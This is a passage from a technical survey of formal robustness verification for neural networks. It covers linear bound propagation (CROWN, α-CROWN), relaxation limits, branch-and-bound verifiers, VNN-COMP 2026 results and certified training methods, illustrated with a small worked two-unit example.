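which changes at a constant rate as α changes, so the best value is at one end. CROWN uses α = 1 when u is at least as large as −l, and α = 0 otherwise.

The verifier then works backwards from the margin. For a lower bound, it replaces each ReLU with its upper line if the unit's coefficient is negative and its lower line if the coefficient is positive. Once it has gone back through the first layer, only a linear function of the inputs is left, and a simple formula gives its minimum. The verifier finds l and u for each hidden unit beforehand by doing the same calculation starting from that unit.

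Both hidden units of the small network have negative coefficients, so the upper lines apply:

margin ≥ c − 7(z1 + 5)/12 − 2·5(z2 + 7)/12

Substituting z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 gives

margin ≥ c − 8.75 − (17/12)·x1 + (1/4)·x2

The right-hand side is smallest at (3, −2), where it equals c − 13.5.

| c | Interval bound | Linear bound | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −7 | −3.5 | −1 |
| 12 | −5 | −1.5 | 1 |
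| 14 | −3 | 0.5 | 3 |

With c = 14, the linear bound proves that the network is robust, but the interval bound does not. With c = 12, the network is still robust, but neither bound proves it.

The choice of lower line can matter a good deal. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, gave both lines the same slope, as a zonotope does. Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN's choice raised the average certified ℓ∞ radius by 21% on an MNIST network and by 26% on a CIFAR-10 network.

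Even so, the slope with the smallest area may not give the best bound on the output, since the area rule ignores what later layers do with the unit. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, therefore adjust all the slopes by gradient steps, a method now known as α-CROWN. If L(x, α) is the linear function left at the end of the backward pass, the method looks for

max over α of [ min over x in S of L(x, α) ]

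Every α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so if the search stops early or gets stuck, the bound may be looser than necessary but is still sound.

In the small network, CROWN sets α = 1 for the first unit and α = 0 for the second, which gives an upper bound of c + 5 on the margin. Setting the first unit's α to 0 lowers the bound to c, the exact maximum. The lower bound doesn't use the lower lines here, so it stays at c − 13.5. In a deeper network both bounds matter, because they set l and u for the next layer.

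### The limit on relaxing units one at a time

A verifier can also keep both lower lines, 0 and z, along with the upper one. The three lines form a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of a single ReLU between l and u. Finding the lowest margin with a triangle for every unit is a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that intervals, zonotopes, CROWN and many related methods cannot give a tighter bound than this linear program if it also supplies the tightest limits for every hidden unit. This result also applies to α-CROWN, which came a year later.

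In the small network with c = 12, the triangle still gives a lower bound of −1.5. At the corner (3, −2), z1 is 1, so h1 should also be 1, but the upper line allows it to be as high as 3.5. No relaxation that relates each unit's output only to its own z can give a better bound. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes a tighter relaxation that still treats units one at a time but relates each output to all of the unit's inputs. This relaxation gives the exact minimum in the small network.

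Salman and colleagues tested how much the limit matters in practice by solving the linear programs for real networks, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The table shows some of their MNIST results, with error rates converted to accuracies. All three networks have two hidden layers of 100 units. The fast method sets its slopes by a fixed rule, and the exact verifier ran for at most an hour on each problem.

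| Training | ℓ∞ radius | Certified, fast method | Certified, best relaxation | Certified, exact verifier | Attacked, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 24.2% | 34.3% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| On PGD examples | 0.1 | 28.7% | 38.4% | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| For provable robustness | 0.1 | 81.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 86.6% |

For the PGD-trained network, solving the relaxation as well as possible raised certified accuracy by about 10 points, and the exact verifier raised it by another 27. Most of the looseness therefore came from the relaxation itself. The gap nearly disappears in the last row, so this looseness is much less of a problem for networks trained with such bounds.

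Xu and colleagues report that α-CROWN can give tighter bounds on the output than a linear program. This is consistent with the limit because the linear program they compare against uses fixed bounds on the hidden units, while α-CROWN improves those bounds as it adjusts the slopes. Salman and colleagues had already tightened the hidden-unit bounds by solving separate linear programs for every hidden unit.

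### Bounding several units together

A multi-neuron relaxation adds constraints that involve several units at once. In the small network, each ReLU is either on or off, which makes four cases. The network is linear within each case. The largest value of h1 + 2·h2 is 11 when both units are on, 8 when only the second is on, 7 when only the first is on, and 0 when both are off. So h1 + 2·h2 ≤ 11 holds everywhere in the square. Adding this constraint raises the lower bound to c − 11, the true minimum, which proves the network robust when c = 12.

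The number of cases doubles with every unit in the group, so groups have to be small. Applying joint constraints throughout a network takes a lot of computation even then. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) use them for only two or three units, chosen from the layer where separate relaxation seems to lose the most precision. They added this step to Marabou, an existing verifier that normally uses DeepPoly bounds and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are inconclusive. They apply the joint constraints only before any splitting.

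They tested it on small MNIST networks, with a limit of 235 minutes per problem. The table shows how many problems each version solved, either by finding a proof or by finding a counterexample. A leaky ReLU lets a small fraction of a negative input through.

| Network (layers × units, where given) | Problems | DeepPoly only | Joint bounds for a few units | Joint bounds for nearly all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
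| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

The selective version solved 99 more problems than DeepPoly alone, but 65 of those were on one network, so the benefit may vary a lot between networks. The last column comes from Shmuel and Katz's own implementation of full multi-neuron relaxation, and other implementations might do better.

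Joint constraints within each layer still do not guarantee an exact answer. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove this with a small example in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*. The first layers of their network can produce the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the point halfway between them, (1, 1). Any convex region that contains the first two points also contains (1, 1). The rest of the network maps (u1, u2) to |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is 0 at (1, 1) but has a minimum of 1 over the points the first layers can produce. Even the best layer-by-layer relaxation therefore gives a lower bound of at most 0.

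In other networks the error can be arbitrarily large, even when the relaxation joins any fixed number of layers. However, Mao and colleagues also show that a multi-neuron relaxation can be made exact by rewriting the network with suitable extra ReLUs or by splitting the input region into enough pieces. Extra ReLUs cannot do the same for the triangle relaxation, which is not exact for any network that computes the larger of two inputs.

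### Attention layers

Vision transformers and language models contain attention layers, which take weighted averages of values from different parts of the input. The weights also depend on the input, so the layer multiplies two uncertain numbers, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies an uncertain number by a fixed weight. Suppose x is at least lx and y is at least ly. Then (x − lx)(y − ly) cannot be negative, which gives a linear lower bound on the product:

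xy ≥ lx·y + ly·x − lx·ly

The error is (x − lx)(y − ly), which can be as large as the product of the two ranges. Doubling both ranges therefore quadruples the largest error, whereas doubling l and u for a ReLU only doubles it.

The weights also come from a softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Every weight therefore depends on every score, and the weights always add up to 1. A verifier that bounds each weight separately ignores this constraint on their sum. For example, if two weights each lie between 0.3 and 0.7 and both values are 10, the weighted average is exactly 10, but bounding the weights separately gives a range from 6 to 14.

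One network in the last table contains both products and softmax, though it is not a transformer. DeepPoly alone did worst on it, solving 10 of 36 problems. It was also the only network on which joint bounds for nearly all units did best, but they took an average of 108 minutes per problem, compared with about one minute for the selective version. Xu and colleagues note that linear relaxation can be applied to transformers automatically, but the resulting bounds are not necessarily tight. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) presents a new implementation of α-CROWN and lists ReLU and sigmoid, but not softmax, among the supported operations.

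### How cost grows with the network

Interval bounds take about as much computation as running the network twice. CROWN's running time grows roughly as m²n³ for m layers of n units each. Every layer needs its own backward pass, and each pass multiplies two n-by-n matrices at every layer it crosses, which takes about n³ steps. Doubling the width multiplies the time by about eight, and doubling the depth by about four. In 2018, CROWN took an average of 17 seconds per image on a single processor core to find a certified ℓ∞ radius for a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 units.

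α-CROWN repeats the calculation at every gradient step, but the work suits graphics processors well. On one such processor, LeCates and Wu's program took an average of 13 seconds per problem for image networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, using 20 steps. At that rate, bounding 10,000 test images would take about a day and a half. Without the graphics processor, 30 of the 200 problems did not finish within five minutes.

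Larger networks also tend to have looser bounds, which faster hardware does not fix. Zhang and colleagues measured the largest ℓ∞ radius at which CROWN could rule out a randomly chosen wrong label. On MNIST, the radius averaged 0.026 for a network with three layers of 1,024 units and 0.010 for one with four such layers. For the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, it was 0.0017, less than half a brightness level if pixel values span a range of 1. Some of this decline may occur because the larger networks are more fragile, but the bounds alone do not show how much.

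## Proofs that search every case

Bound propagation can fail to prove that a robust network is robust. An exact verifier avoids this failure by dividing the problem into cases until it has settled every one. It is complete, meaning it always reaches an answer given enough time. It should also be sound, meaning it never reports a false property as proved. The main obstacle is time, because the number of cases can double with every ReLU.

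### Why exact verification is hard

In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed that deciding whether a ReLU network makes a mistake anywhere in a perturbation set is NP-complete. A proposed mistake is quick to check, but a fast method for always finding one if it exists would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method.

Checking a solution is quick because the solution can be a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once these are fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can find its lowest margin. Turning a known hard problem into a network is enough to show that finding a solution is hard. The usual choice is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether clauses such as "A or B or not C" can all be true at once.

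Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems made this way. Each logical variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). A formula with v variables and k clauses needs one hidden layer of k + 2v ReLUs, and the following construction has that size. The clause "A or B or not C" becomes

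ReLU(1 − A − B − (1 − C))

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

Inputs between 0 and 1 could cheat. If every variable is ½, each three-part clause adds up to 1.5 and counts as true. Two more ReLUs for each variable prevent this:

ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1)

This is zero when A is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output adds up these values and must not be positive. An input that meets both conditions exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast exact verifier would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

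NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. The test problems included 100 formulas with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved all of them within a time limit of about 100 seconds each.

### Handing the network to a solver

An exact verifier can describe the network to a general-purpose solver. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a set of logical conditions can hold together, where the conditions may include equations and inequalities. For a ReLU with input z and output h, the condition is

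(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z ≤ 0 and h = 0)

The verifier adds the equations for the weights, the limits on the input and the requirement that the margin is zero or less. If no values meet all the conditions, the network is robust. When NeuralSAT, a current verifier, finds that a combination of on and off units is impossible, it records a rule that excludes that combination from the rest of the search.

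Mixed-integer programming replaces the "or" with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If l and u are the lower and upper limits on z, with l < 0 < u, the conditions are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the same conditions would describe the triangle relaxation from the previous section. The solver starts with that relaxation and then tries a = 0 and a = 1 separately where it needs to. Tighter limits l and u make the triangle smaller, so good bound propagation also helps an exact solver.

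### The aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues built an SMT solver called Reluplex, which extends the simplex method for linear programs. It lets a ReLU's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU function, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only when the repairs keep failing.

"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" applies its method to the networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The system has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers. Each network takes five inputs that describe the encounter and gives a score to each of five possible advisories, and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen. The properties checked cover whole classes of encounters, not small changes to a single encounter. For example, one requires the score for "clear of conflict" to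 stay below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

According to Ladner and colleagues, the original run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The ACAS Xu problems are now a standard test. It checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, which makes 186 problems. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. A counterexample is a specific encounter in which a network violates the property. The verifier α,β-CROWN completed many of the proofs in about two seconds each. Part of the improvement since 2017 comes from faster hardware, especially graphics processors.

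### Branch and bound

Most exact verifiers now use branch and bound. The verifier calculates a lower bound on the margin and stops if the bound is positive. Otherwise, it splits the problem in two and bounds each part. It usually splits on a ReLU whose input can be positive or negative. The ReLU is on in one part and off in the other, so it is linear in both and needs no relaxation.

The small network from the earlier sections, with c = 12, needs two splits. Its linear bound is −1.5. If unit 1 is off, h1 is 0 and h2 is at most 5, so the margin is at least 12 − 10 = 2. If unit 1 is on, h1 = x1 + x2 and

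margin ≥ 12 − (x1 + x2) − 2·5(x1 − x2 + 7)/12

The right-hand side is lowest at (3, 4), where it is 0. That does not prove a positive margin, so the verifier splits unit 2 in this part only.

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| not split | not split | −1.5 | split unit 1 |
| off | not split | 2 | proved |
| on | not split | 0 | split unit 2 |
| on | off | 5 | proved |
| on | on | 1 | proved |

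The three proved cases cover the whole square, so the margin is never below 1, which is the true minimum.

When a bound fails, the verifier can also look for a mistake at the input where the bound is lowest. Before any split, the linear bound is lowest at (3, −2). With c = 12, the real margin there is 1, so this input is not a counterexample. With c = 10, the real margin is −1, so the verifier has found a counterexample without splitting.

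### Using the splits to tighten the bounds

A split also restricts the inputs. When unit 1 is off, x1 + x2 cannot be positive, yet the bound of 2 comes from (3, −2), where the sum is 1. A linear program could take the restriction into account, but solving one for every case is slow. β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead adds a multiple of the restriction to the linear bound:

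margin ≥ 12 − 2·5(x1 − x2 + 7)/12 + β·(x1 + x2), with β ≥ 0

The new term is zero or negative for inputs where unit 1 is off, so the bound remains valid. It raises the right-hand side for inputs outside this case, such as (3, −2). The best value of β is 5/6, which raises the bound from 2 to 2.83. The verifier finds β and the slopes α together by gradient steps, and a graphics processor can do this for many cases at once. α,β-CROWN is named after this combination.

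Cutting planes are extra constraints that every real input satisfies but some points in the relaxation violate. The joint constraint h1 + 2·h2 ≤ 11 from the previous section is an example, and it would make both splits unnecessary. α,β-CROWN can also derive cuts from its search. Once it has proved that the network makes no mistake when, for example, unit 3 is on and unit 8 is off, a cut can exclude that combination from all remaining cases.

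### Choosing what to split and where to look

The order of the splits affects how many the verifier needs. With c = 13, splitting unit 1 of the small network gives bounds of 3 and 1, which completes the proof. Splitting unit 2 gives 6 when it is off but leaves the bound at −0.5 when it is on, so the verifier must split again. The two units have equally wide input ranges, and unit 2 has the larger weight, so a simple rule based on width and weight would pick unit 2, the worse choice.

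In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) propose a rule that would pick the right unit. They take the point where the bound is lowest and measure how far each relaxation is from the true ReLU there. In the small network, that point is (3, −2), where the upper line gives 3.5 instead of 1 for unit 1 but is exact for unit 2. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, verification needed fewer cases and less time with their rule than with established ones.

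Another approach is to try out several splits before choosing one. The standard rule in α,β-CROWN, filtered smart branching, tries one split on each of a shortlist of units. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, try splits two levels deep, but only near the start of the search, where a bad choice does the most damage. In the verifier Marabou, they score a split by how many other units it settles as on or off. If it settles p units in one half and q in the other, the score is

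p·q / (p + q + 1)

Five units in each half score 2.3, while nine and one score only 0.8, so the rule favours splits that make both halves easier.

Lookahead raised the number of problems Marabou solved on one benchmark from 30 to 47 out of 235. This was the largest gain, and with other settings of the method Marabou solved as few as 36. On four MNIST networks with 500 problems each, the change ranged from three fewer solved problems to eleven more. α,β-CROWN solved 619 of 1,072 problems with lookahead and 617 without it, but the proofs that needed splitting took 15% to 24% less time on average with lookahead.

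Trial splits can also produce facts that the verifier can reuse later. If a unit must be on in both halves of a trial split, it must be on in the whole problem, and the verifier never needs to split it. In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) collect such facts throughout the search. This helped Marabou and α,β-CROWN prove up to 34% more problems.

A verifier can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, so it saves time to start with the cases most likely to contain one. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) ranks cases by how negative their bounds are and how many splits they have had. This made verification up to 25 times faster on MNIST problems and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10 problems. The method helps most when a counterexample exists, because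 a proof has to cover every case regardless of order.

When a network has few inputs, the verifier can divide the input region instead of the ReLUs. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs gives 32 smaller boxes with tighter bounds, but doing the same for all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image would give 2 to the power 3,072 boxes. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) recommends input splitting for control problems and describes how to use the linear bound to choose which input to halve.

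### The verification competition

The organisers of VNN-COMP have compared verifiers every year since 2020, and they now run them all on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark scores 100. In 2025, α,β-CROWN came first and NeuralSAT second (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). That competition had 16 regular benchmarks and the 2026 one had 24, with 3,373 problems, so their total scores are not comparable.

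These are the top four of the 13 verifiers in 2026, along with a deliberately simple one for comparison.

| Place | Verifier | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | linear bounds, branch and bound, cuts |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | linear bounds, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming, branch and bound |
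| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | zonotopes, branch and bound |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | SMT-style search with learned rules |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | PGD attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN |

Vibecheck was new, and a coding agent wrote it. Two people at Stony Brook University developed it over two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. NeuralSAT would have finished third without the penalties for 94 answers that the organisers counted as wrong.

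SuperSimple never splits a problem into cases, so comparing it with the winner gives a rough idea of how much splitting helps. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Some of that gap may come from its hardware, since it ran without a graphics processor.

### How large the verified networks are

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The table shows how many problems α,β-CROWN solved on six of the 2026 benchmarks. The time per problem is an average where the time limit varied or where Ladner and colleagues give only a total.

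| Benchmark | Parameters | Time per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Image networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Networks trained to be verifiable | not listed | 6 minutes | 38 of 60 |
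| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

The vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers and a simpler kind of normalisation than ordinary transformers, and they classify only about 60% of unchanged images correctly. Even so, α,β-CROWN could not settle 77 of the 200 problems when each pixel value could change by just 1/255. The benchmark excludes problems that plain CROWN could prove easily and those in which PGD found a mistake. The verifier ACT scored 200 out of 200 here, although it finished tenth overall and gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The benchmark is unlikely to expose a false proof because it leaves out the problems with known mistakes.

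VGG-16 is about two thousand times larger, but some of its problems are much easier because they change only a single pixel. That leaves most ReLUs firmly on or off, so the verifier has few cases to split. At the other extreme, problems change all 150,528 input values. The benchmark's description does not give the sizes of the changes, and 18 solved problems are weak evidence of how robust VGG-16 is in general.

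The sentence classifiers read 30 numbers that a separate language model calculates from a sentence. The verifier checks only the small classifier, not the language model. Each problem covers a box of possible inputs that contains the numbers for several rewordings of one sentence. In 662 of the 1,080 boxes, the classifier got at least one point wrong, though some of these points may not correspond to any real sentence.

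Networks trained to be verifiable can still take a lot of computation to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN did not reach an answer for 2,994 of 60,000 test images across six such networks. For one CIFAR-10 network, it timed out on 14% of the images.

### Proofs against changes to a few pixels

An attacker might be limited to changing a few pixels but able to give them any value. The number of changed pixels is called the ℓ0 distance. A 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, so a verifier cannot check them one by one. The most it can do quickly is compute a linear bound for the whole perturbation set by adding up the effects of the five most damaging pixels, but this bound is often too loose.

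Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, split the problem by where the changed pixels lie. In each case, at least a certain number of them lie in a chosen group. If the bound fails, the verifier either fixes one more changed pixel or replaces the group with smaller, overlapping groups. For example, if at least two changed pixels lie in the group {1, 3, 7, 8}, then at least two lie in {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} or {3, 7, 8}, because every pair from the larger group appears in one of these. Before starting, the verifier samples cases to estimate which plan will be fastest. It uses mixed-integer programming for any cases it cannot split further.

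Across eleven networks that classify digits or pictures of clothing, the method proved 641 of 740 images robust to five changed pixels, compared with 375 for the best earlier verifier. With six changed pixels, it proved 367 of 646. These totals exclude images for which an attack had already succeeded. The smallest digit network derived from VNN-COMP classified all 100 images correctly. Attacks that changed up to five pixels were known for 43 of these images, and the method proved 52 robust and left 5 undecided.

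The results for larger images are much weaker. Deng and colleagues tested only ten CIFAR-10 images on one network, with three changed pixels, and proved four of the five candidates. The experiments ran on a server with four high-end graphics processors, and most images had a time limit of 30 minutes.

### Controllers that act repeatedly

The ACAS Xu properties concern one piece of advice at a time. Proving that each piece obeys a rule does not show that two aircraft will stay apart, because the advice changes the aircraft's path and therefore the network's next input. Closed-loop verification covers this cycle. It starts with a set of possible states, bounds the controller's output, calculates where the vehicle could go, and uses the result as the starting set for the next step.

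Any looseness in the bounds carries over to the next step. If each step widened the set by an extra 5%, the set would be more than eleven times too wide after 50 steps. An adaptive cruise control problem in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) has that many steps. The car ahead brakes suddenly, and the verifier must show that the car behind keeps a safe distance for five seconds. The controller, which has only five layers of 20 units, gives a new command every tenth of a second.

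Another problem uses VerticalCAS, a system that tells a pilot to climb or descend. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, each with five hidden layers of 20 units. The system issues an advisory every second, and the aircraft must never come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The pilot can respond with different accelerations, so the verifier has to follow every permitted response.

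Four tools took part in 2026, on 12 problems, and the organisers did not rank them. CROWN-Reach combines the linear bounds of α-CROWN with polynomial approximations of the vehicle's motion, while CORA uses a curved generalisation of zonotopes. Immrax models the controller as acting continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so it checks a slightly different system. These proofs all also depend on equations for how the vehicle moves, so a proof about the cruise controller applies to a real car only as far as those equations describe the car's motion.

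## Training networks that can be verified

A network can resist strong attacks and still be almost impossible to verify. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The network kept 73.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a branch-and-bound verifier with up to ten minutes per image could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. Certified training chooses weights that make verification easier. A network of the same design trained this way had slightly lower accuracy under attack, 70.7%, but a certified accuracy of 64.4% on the same 500 images.

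The two-unit network from the earlier sections shows how weights affect a proof. With c = 14, its margin is never below 3, but its interval bound is −3, because the two units are largest at different corners of the square. If training changed the second unit from ReLU(x1 − x2) to ReLU(x1), both units would be largest at the same corner, (3, 4), and the interval bound would be exact.

| Second unit | Margin at the original input | True minimum | Interval bound |
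|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1 − x2) | 13 | 3 | −3 |
| ReLU(x1) | 13 | 1 | 1 |

The changed network is less robust, but a method that needs very little computation can now prove that it is robust. PGD training would not tend to produce this change, because it lowers the loss at individual points and does not account for how loose the bounds are.

### The interval-bound loss

Let mi be the lower bound that interval propagation gives for the score of the correct class minus the score of wrong class i. The interval-bound loss is

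log( 1 + exp(−m1) + exp(−m2) + … )

with one term for each wrong class. This is ordinary cross-entropy with every margin replaced by its lower bound. Since cross-entropy falls as any margin rises, the interval-bound loss can never be below the true worst-case loss. In the small network, the change lowers it from 3.05 to 0.31, while the true worst-case loss rises from 0.05 to 0.31.

Training on the full radius from the start tends to fail, because the intervals of an untrained network can grow enormously from layer to layer. Gowal and colleagues therefore raised ε gradually from zero to its final value, over hundreds of passes through the training data in some later versions. During this ramp-up they minimised

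κ · clean loss + (1 − κ) · interval-bound loss

and lowered κ from 1. Later researchers shortened the ramp-up by choosing starting weights that keep the intervals from exploding. While κ is above zero, the weighted sum is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

Networks trained on interval bounds alone have low clean accuracy, because the loss penalises any weights that widen the intervals, including useful ones. More recent methods weaken this penalty by combining the bounds with an attack.

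SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses PGD to find a damaging point. It then computes interval bounds over a small box around that point, shifted if necessary to stay inside the perturbation set. In the small network, PGD ends at (3, 4). A box with a tenth of the full radius covers x1 from 2.4 to 3 and x2 from 3.4 to 4. The second unit is off throughout this box, so the interval bound on the margin is 7, although the margin falls to 3 elsewhere in the square.

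MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2024, minimises

α · interval-bound loss + (1 − α) · loss on the PGD example

The table compares these losses for the original small network with c = 14.

| Loss | Value | Relation to the true worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| PGD example | 0.0009 | never above it |
| SABR, a tenth of the radius | 0.0009 | can be above or below it |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.01 | 0.031 | can be above or below it |
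| True worst case | 0.049 | |
| Interval bound | 3.05 | never below it |

Only the interval-bound loss is a true upper bound on the worst-case loss, but certificates for networks trained with SABR or MTL-IBP are just as reliable, because a verifier checks the finished network over the whole perturbation set.

### Why loose bounds train better networks

Tighter bounds prove more about a given network, but training with them can produce networks with lower certified accuracy. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with different bounds at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. Certified accuracy was 86.8% with intervals, 70.2% with CROWN and 69.8% with zonotopes. A hybrid method whose bounds are always at least as tight as intervals reached 83.7%.

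A perfect training algorithm would provably do at least as well with the hybrid as with intervals, so the trouble must lie in the search for good weights. Two properties of the tighter bounds make this search difficult. The loss can jump when a weight changes slightly, and it can be so sensitive to the weights that gradients are reliable only for tiny steps.

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, give an example with one unit, ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1. CROWN switches the line it uses to bound the ReLU from below when w crosses zero. Its lower bound on the output is 1, which is exact, for w just below zero, and close to 0 for w just above zero. At w = 0.1, the gradient of this bound points towards larger w, so training to raise the bound would increase w, although decreasing w to just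 below zero would raise the bound from 0.1 to 1. The interval lower bound is 1 on both sides of zero.

Balauca and colleagues then tested the explanation by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, which removes the jumps. This smoothing raised certified accuracy with CROWN's bounds from 90.0% to 91.9%. The best result with intervals was 91.2%, obtained without smoothing. The tighter bounds gave the better result once the loss was smooth, which supports the explanation, but the margin was less than one point. The amount of smoothing must be chosen carefully, because too much flattens out good solutions as well as bad ones.

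Another part of the explanation may be that networks adapt to the bounds used in training, as the small network did. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier work showing that interval training, unlike other training methods, tightens a network's interval bounds.

### Retuning the established methods

Every certified training method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. Researchers usually publish one combination of the two, so a new method can look better because its designers tuned it more carefully or chose a different balance. Kaulen and colleagues searched for the best combinations across the whole range of trade-offs, with 300 training runs for each method on each test. They checked the most promising networks with α,β-CROWN, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image.

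The table compares some of their CIFAR-10 results with those of CTBench, a 2025 benchmark that tuned each method for a single balance. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output.

| Method | 2/255, CTBench | 2/255, retuned | 8/255, CTBench | 8/255, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 67.5 / 56.0 | 69.2 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
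| CROWN-IBP | 67.6 / 57.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 52.5 / 34.4 |
| SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 80.2 / 64.4 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 56.1 / 34.3 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 54.2 / 35.3 |

At a radius of 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP are still clearly ahead, but retuning cut MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP in certified accuracy from 7.3 points to 3.6. At 8/255, plain interval training from 2018 certifies as many images as any newer method in the table, and the newer methods mainly add a few points of clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this radius has stalled.

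All these figures are probably too high, because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by their results on the test images. This is common in the field, and they did it so that their figures would be comparable. When they held out a fifth of the training images and chose settings on those instead, nearly all the results got worse, though some of that drop may come from having fewer images left to train on.

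### Learning from a robust teacher

PGD-trained networks are more accurate than certified ones, both on clean images and under attack. In two methods from 2026, a student network learns to imitate a PGD-trained teacher while also training on interval bounds.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, compares the last hidden layers of the student and teacher networks. It penalises the student when its values for an attacked image, or the interval bounds on those values, are far from the teacher's values for the clean image. The rest of the loss is closely related to MTL-IBP. Averaged over six runs at 2/255, training with the teacher raised clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 54.1% to 55.2%, while certified accuracy hardly changed (34.9% and 35.1%).

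The method of Melis and colleagues, AD-CERT, compares class probabilities instead:

(1 − α) · D( teacher's probabilities for x, student's for x′ ) + α · interval-bound loss

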